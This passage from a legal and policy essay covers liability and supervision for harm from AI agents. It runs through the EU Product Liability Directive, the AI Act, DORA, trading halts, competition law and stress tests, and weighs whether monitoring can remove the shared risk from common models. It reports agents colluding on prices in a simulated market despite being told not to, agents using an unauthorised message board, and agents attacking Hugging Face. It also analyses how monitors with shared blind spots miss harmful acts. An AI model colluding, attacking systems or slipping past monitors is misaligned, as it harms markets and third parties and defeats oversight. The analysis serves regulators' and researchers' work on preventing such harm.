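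Beckers and Teubner criticise strict liability for treating an algorithm as a dangerous object and ignoring its ability to make decisions. They also think it unfair to make the operator pay for risks that programmers, producers or a whole industry created. The second objection is stronger, because the operator may be unable to recover the money from them. But legislators can choose who is strictly liable. They could hold the operator liable for a robot that it controls closely, and the software company for a robot whose behaviour depends mostly on that company's updates.

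Strict liability works much less well for financial losses. If a shop's pricing program finds a way to charge less, rival shops lose customers, but the shop should not have to compensate them. Beckers and Teubner make a similar point about trading, where strict liability would cover losses from lawful decisions. A claim for a financial loss therefore needs a test of wrongful conduct. All three of their original cases involve damage to finances or reputation, and their proposals are most useful for these losses. For physical injuries, it seems better to compensate the victim first and let the firms argue about the source afterwards.

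### Legal personality for software

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a separate legal status, which could make them liable for the damage they cause. A robot can pay compensation only if someone gives it money or insurance, and that person could insure the robot's owner instead. Separate status might also protect careless firms. If a firm gave its robot $10,000 and the robot caused $1 million of damage, the victim could be left with $990,000 of unpaid losses.

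Beckers and Teubner reject full legal personality unless algorithms one day act in their own interest. For now, they want agents to have only enough legal capacity to make contracts for a user, carry out the user's duties and breach them. Teubner (2018), in an article on the University of Oxford's law blog, had gone further, arguing that all three of his solutions required limited legal personhood, whether for agents, associations or risk pools. In the later article, only algorithms that act as assistants receive this status. Beckers and Teubner treat an algorithm in an association as a member of a network, and one in a swarm as only part of a risk pool.

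Teubner's proposal led to a debate in 2019 on Verfassungsblog, a German public law blog. He opened it by arguing that software agents need their own legal status to prevent a growing gap in responsibility. Auer (2019) replied in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* that such a status is neither necessary nor suitable. For example, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not depend on whether the business is a company or a partnership.

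Auer also argues that the threat of liability cannot influence software as it influences people. An employee may act more carefully to avoid paying damages, but a program has no such worry, and its makers could program it not to exceed its authority. This is a good argument against making the software liable, but a weaker one against making the user liable, since a company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to choose a safer agent or use it less. Programmers also cannot rule out every harmful action if they cannot foresee them all.

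Auer's most basic objection is that an uncompensated loss is not necessarily a gap in the law. People normally bear their own accidental losses unless somebody breached a duty. If lightning destroys a barn, the owner cannot expect a neighbour to pay. Auer would therefore develop stricter standards for programming and using software, and rules that place the burden of proof on whoever controls the area where a problem arose.

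Beckers and Teubner's best answer concerns firms that replace employees with software. Suppose a bank pays $100,000 a year in compensation for its clerks' mistakes, then replaces the clerks with an agent that makes the same mistakes. If the bank is no longer liable, it saves $100,000 a year by leaving its customers with the losses. Ochs reports their broader argument that such immunity encourages too much risky activity. But a legislature could make firms liable for their software as they are for their staff, without giving the software legal status. That would keep the most useful part of the user's rule and avoid much of Auer's criticism.

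Verfassungsblog's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019) gives a philosophical analysis of the ideas of agency and responsibility behind Teubner's proposal. A program may be able to act without being able to bear responsibility. A guard dog acts when it bites a visitor, but the law holds its owner liable. A court can therefore make a user pay for a program's action without deciding whether the program deserves blame.

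### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

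The Directive helps claimants who cannot see inside a complex product. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product did not meet mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

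If the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage when the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

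The presumptions partly offset the incentive to keep poor records. If the delivery robot's manufacturer refuses to hand over the log after a court order, the court will presume that the robot was defective. Under Beckers and Teubner's network rule, by contrast, a missing log can reduce what a user pays.

Some of the Directive's rules indirectly cover harm from independent decisions, joint decisions and links between systems, although the Directive does not distinguish between them. When judging whether a product is defective, a court considers the product's ability to learn after sale and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The pedestrian could therefore recover full compensation from the robot's manufacturer, even if a defective map had also contributed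 to the accident.

Liability remains hard to establish when two safe products interact in an unforeseeable way. Suppose two robots reliably avoid people when alone, but their signals interfere when the robots meet, and one hits a pedestrian. If neither manufacturer could reasonably have expected this, a court may find that neither robot was defective. The presumptions do not help the pedestrian if the manufacturers can show that both products were as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

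Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. They cannot claim for property that they use only for professional purposes, or for data that they use even partly for those purposes. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses. It would therefore not help Li's company, the firm in the Panama Papers case, the investors in the flash crash or Hugging Face.

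In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more kinds of loss. Once a court had accepted that a defendant was at fault, it could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The directive would not have created different rules for different sources of harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims for purely financial losses still depend mainly on each country's contract and tort law.

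## Supervision and preventive rules for each source

Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it happens, while supervisors try to prevent it. Most supervisory rules address only one source of harm. For example, a rule may require each bank to test its own software, but those tests do not show what happens when a hundred banks' programs react to one another.

### The EU AI Act and single systems

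The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, select job candidates or decide who receives public benefits. The developer has to assess the system's risks, document it, make it log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Reed and colleagues list five duties for the business that uses it:

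- follow the developer's instructions;
- assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure the input data are good enough;
- monitor the system and keep its logs;
- suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk.

These duties suit autonomy risk because they concern one system and the people in charge of it. But the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, not by how much they decide for themselves. A program that scores loan applicants is high-risk even if a bank clerk makes the final decision, while an agent that trades billions of dollars of shares usually is not, and neither is the restaurant agent that switches off the cold store.

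The Act partly addresses links between systems by requiring a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, a loan-scoring program should be able to handle faulty data from a credit agency's program. This duty mainly protects the high-risk system itself and gives less protection to the people and systems it interacts with.

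The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties:

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (the European Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as loan scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
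| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Reed and colleagues doubt that detailed process rules will make systems safer. A regulator can check whether a company ran a test and filed a report without asking whether either reduced the risk. The rules may also require steps that make no sense for a particular use and miss risks that nobody expected when the EU passed the Act in 2024.

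### Why "systemic risk" in the AI Act concerns one model

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. The developer has to document the model's training and testing and give information to companies that build on the model. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer also has to evaluate and reduce that risk, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents.

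The Act links systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because the model has many business users, but it still assesses one model at a time.

One reason is that the Act grew out of EU product safety law, which gives duties to whoever makes a product. Another is that a developer can count the calculations and test the model before release, but nobody can measure in advance how thousands of customers' agents will interact. The Act's preamble does mention events that set off a chain reaction across a city or an industry. A developer can look for such reactions among copies of its own model, but it seldom has access to its competitors' agents.

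Suppose ten developers each train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ calculations on much the same data. Each model falls below the threshold, even if all ten make the same mistake and their customers' agents fail together. A single model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations is above it, even if hardly anyone uses it.

The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a model's release. This exemption may well cover the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

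### Suppliers that many firms share

Two sets of rules deal with common-cause failures in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and the UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Both let financial supervisors oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once.

The EU has designated 19 suppliers under DORA, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it, but this threat is weak when banks have no alternative supplier. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and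 Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

In July 2026, the UK designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as its first four critical third parties. On 17 November it added five more, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. Microsoft and Google supply models, but oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, so designating either company does not automatically bring its models under supervision.

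Designated suppliers have to assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with severe disruptions and practise handling incidents. The banks keep their own duties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that they remain responsible for checking suppliers and planning for failures. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, supervises financial firms and markets.)

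These regimes are better suited to outages than to services that keep running but give wrong answers. The UK's legal test is whether a failure or disruption in a service could threaten financial stability. When a cloud provider goes down, every customer notices within minutes. But a hundred banks could lend too much because they rely on a model that underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, and the model would still pass every continuity test.

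The regimes also don't require firms to rely less on shared suppliers. A more resilient supplier fails less often, but when it does fail, just as many systems are exposed. DORA requires banks to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, but it doesn't limit that dependence. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after recent outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank warned firms against relying on a single provider of critical software.

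### Trading halts and segmentation

Stock exchanges have the most direct rules against cascades. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators approved price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 therefore cannot suddenly trade at $37, or at one cent as Accenture's did in 2010, but it can still fall a long way in several steps.

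The whole US stock market also pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes until the next day. The 7% pause took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

A halt gives buyers time to look for bargains and people time to check their programs, but it can also cause new problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders could not value many funds while some of the shares in them were halted, so the halts made some prices less reliable. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling, which would mean the rule strengthened the feedback it was supposed to stop.

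Other rules limit the links between firms. International banking standards generally cap a bank's exposure to any one customer at 25% of its core capital, so that one bankruptcy is less likely to cause another. DORA requires financial firms to design their networks so that they can cut or divide connections immediately. This would help against a technical fault, but not if one firm's agent persuades another's to make a harmful payment through a channel that both are supposed to use.

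Trading halts work because an exchange receives every order and can refuse them all. Most agents don't interact through a central system like this. If thousands of shopping agents on the open internet start copying one another's purchases, no operator can pause them all.

### Competition law and collective action

Competition law punishes sellers who agree to fix prices, even if they use software to do it. In 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals. The sellers had programmed their pricing software to carry out the agreement.

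A shared program can also count as the means of coordination. The operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that the system would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that if an agency knew of the message and did not object, a court could presume it had joined a price-fixing arrangement. In the United States, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for using competing landlords' private data. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using recent data of this kind in its recommendations.

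Pricing programs that learn separately to keep prices high are harder to regulate, because their owners haven't agreed to anything or shared information. Competition authorities can still act without an agreement in some cases, such as by blocking a merger that would make tacit collusion more likely. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also investigate a whole market and impose changes even if no company has broken the law. Such an investigation usually takes more than a year, and the programs may have changed several times by then.

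The same problem could arise in financial markets. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude and make prices more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In the simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built, telling the models not to collude had little effect, but monitoring with fines reduced collusion. The monitoring program worked from a public file that listed the offences, the penalty for each and how firms could regain good standing. It judged firms by their effect on the market, not by their messages, and recorded each penalty in a log that nobody could alter. A real authority would need similar data on every seller and the power to fine conduct that is now usually legal. It would also risk punishing firms that specialise for good reasons.

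### Disclosure duties and identifiers

The AI Act has two rules against hidden operation. Developers have to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. And a business or public body that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people has to tell them so. Under this second rule, which applies from December 2027, the Dutch parents would have learned that a program was involved in their benefit applications, but not that their nationality raised their scores.

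Both rules protect people, not other systems. When an agent orders from a shop's website without contacting the staff, nobody has to tell the shop that the customer is a program. The Act also makes developers list many high-risk systems in an EU database, but the database lists products, so it cannot show which agent sent a particular order.

EU rules for financial markets go further. They require trading firms to mark orders that come from an algorithm and to record which algorithm made the decision. A supervisor can then check whether a sudden wave of selling came from one firm's programs or many firms'. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a similar proposal for agents in general, which would give each one an unforgeable identifier and a permanent record of its actions.

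To help separate the sources of harm, an identifier should be traceable to both the operator and the model. If the hundred orders that overloaded the shop's website all came from one operator, the shop would then know whom to contact. If they came from a hundred operators using the same model, a shared flaw would be plausible, though the operators might all want the same product.

Identifiers would also make it easier to track what people buy and read, since an agent's activity reveals a lot about its user. A trusted body could hold the names and release them only after an incident. Criminals would not register, but a website could refuse or slow down requests without a valid identifier.

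### AI stress tests in the United Kingdom

In a stress test, a supervisor asks how firms would cope with a severe but plausible shock. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the same date, including on who should be held responsible for harm caused through AI. Reed and colleagues say the stress tests were also due by the end of 2026, but the recommendation as the Bank quotes it has no deadline.

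The Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026), then the deputy governor for financial stability, promised in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank would take AI into account in its existing stress tests and in exercises for cyberattacks and other disruptions. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. The Bank judged in April that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

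Supervisors have to test banks' plans together, because testing banks one at a time would miss the most important effects. Suppose ten banks each plan to sell £1 billion of bonds if prices fall by 5%, and the market can absorb £3 billion a day. Each plan looks safe by itself, but together the banks would try to sell £10 billion. If agents do the trading, supervisors could run copies of them in a simulated market instead of asking managers what they would do.

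The Bank is working with foreign authorities on simulations of this kind to find out when trading agents would herd. It may also study whether firms could give agents goals that take account of the public interest, such as selling more slowly when prices are falling. A firm that did this alone could lose money to faster rivals, so the practice would probably have to be required of all firms.

The Bank of England and the FCA have also carried out their fourth survey of AI use in finance, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)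 reports that the committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows.

### Supervising users who lack knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues argue that agents undermine the assumptions behind this kind of supervision. Regulators assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities, that people make its decisions, and that those people can explain what went wrong. All three assumptions can fail when a bank uses an agent whose weaknesses only the supplier knows.

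Firms may even have reason not to monitor their agents closely. If a bank finds through close monitoring that its agent treats some customers unfairly, the evidence could show a breach of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act at once. With less monitoring, the bank can claim that it didn't know about the unfair treatment.

A strict regulator could reply that the bank chose to use the agent and should answer for the results. Data protection authorities have taken this position. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, and that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this excuse. But holding the bank responsible does not give it the information it needs to prevent the next failure.

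Reed and colleagues propose three changes:

- **Supply chain.** Regulators should make sure that users get information from developers and other suppliers, either through contracts or by regulating the suppliers directly. The FCA already makes firms secure such terms when they outsource IT services.
- **Standard of conduct.** Until better measures exist, an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach by comparing driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers.
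- **Oversight during operation.** Reviewers should see logs and test results while the agent is running, and may need the power to suspend it. Much of this work would require AI. A review for the FCA, the Mills Review, has recommended a supervisory system of this kind that would also look for patterns across firms.

The human standard is a sensible test for one agent, but it can understate the risk from a group of agents. Suppose the credit officers at 100 banks each misjudge 1% of loans, mostly on different days. The banks replace them with agents that also misjudge 1%, but they all make their mistakes on the same day. Each agent meets the human standard, yet the banks' losses now coincide. A standard for shared models should therefore include how often the agents using them fail at the same time.

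Oversight during operation would also have limits. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board before the July attack and let the test continue, so reviewers need not only logs but also the authority and judgment to act on them. A supervisory system that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors they do. The proposal to regulate suppliers also deserves some weight because Microsoft, which would face more regulation under it, helped to fund the research.

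### Whether monitoring can remove the shared risk

Nagaraj and Lee go further, claiming that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the minimum that a common shock sets for a group's worst losses, and that the only remedy is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. The earlier example of a $100 shock on 1% of days, with an expected shortfall of $21, can test this claim.

| Change | Expected shortfall |
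|---|---|
| None | $21 |
| Half the systems stop using the shared component and face no other common shock | $11 |
| Monitoring halves the damage of each shock | $11 |
| Monitoring, when nobody can stop or reverse the damage | $21 |

Monitoring can therefore lower the floor as much as structural change does if people can stop or undo half the damage, but to remove the floor they would have to stop or undo all of it. For example, CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

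Nagaraj and Lee's stronger result, that monitoring makes no difference at all, holds only if the harm is irreversible and reviewers cannot intercept it. Their model of monitoring over time makes a related assumption, "commit-exogeneity", that supervision does not change how often an agent commits itself to an irreversible act. Suppose the chance of such an act is 1% a year, or about 10% over ten years. Under this assumption, monitoring leaves both figures unchanged. But if reviewers intercept nine attempts in ten, the chance over ten years falls to about 1%.

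Whether monitoring can prevent irreversible harm depends on how people have designed the system. If an agent's emails go out immediately, nobody has time to stop it from sending a confidential file, but a ten-minute delay would allow for review. UK banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Nagaraj and Lee could fairly answer that such a delay is itself a structural change made in advance. But the claim then becomes the less striking one that monitoring can prevent irreversible harm only if somebody has first made time for it.

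Their argument is more persuasive about groups of monitors. If each monitor independently misses 20% of harmful acts, three together miss only 0.8%. But if all three also share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful acts, they miss about 5.8%, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot can't bring that below 5%.

Limiting shared dependence has drawbacks too. A rule that no model may serve more than 30% of banks would push some banks towards less accurate or less secure models, and models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. But firms are unlikely to find the right balance by themselves. Suppose a precaution costs a bank $1 million and would save it $800,000 in losses and other banks $5 million. The bank has no financial reason to take the precaution, although it would save the banks as a group $5.8 million. Nagaraj and Lee derive the same result for firms that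 can infect one another, and this mismatch is a good reason for a supervisor to set limits.

### Harms that fall to no supervisor

The largest gap concerns systems with different owners that each follow the rules but cause harm only in combination. Finance has supervisors responsible for the whole system, but few other industries do.

| Harm from systems with different owners | Who could act beforehand |
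|---|---|
| Trading agents all sell as prices fall | Exchanges and financial supervisors |
| Shops' pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement | The competition authority in the UK, after a market investigation, but often nobody elsewhere |
| Many small firms' agents make the same mistake because their models are alike | The European Commission, if a model counts as a systemic risk, but otherwise usually nobody |
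| Patients' agents book far more appointments than the patients need | The clinic, but no supervisor responsible for how the agents interact |

Suppose a clinic has 300 appointments a week and 150 patients who each want one. Each patient's agent reserves three and holds them until the patient chooses. The first 100 agents take all 300, so the other 50 patients find nothing. Once the first 100 patients choose, 200 appointments will become free, but perhaps too late for anyone to use.

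The patients have made no agreement, the agents may run on different models, and each booking reasonably serves one person. A health regulator can inspect the clinic and a data protection authority can check how each company handles patients' data, but neither is responsible for how the agents interact. Neither is likely to notice the interaction, because each company's logs show only its own customers' successful bookings.

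The clinic can solve this problem by allowing one reservation per patient, because every booking passes through its website. If the agents spread their reservations over 40 independent clinics, each clinic could enforce its own limit and still lose appointments to patients who never come. To stop that, the clinics would have to share their booking records, and no supervisor is responsible for making them do so.
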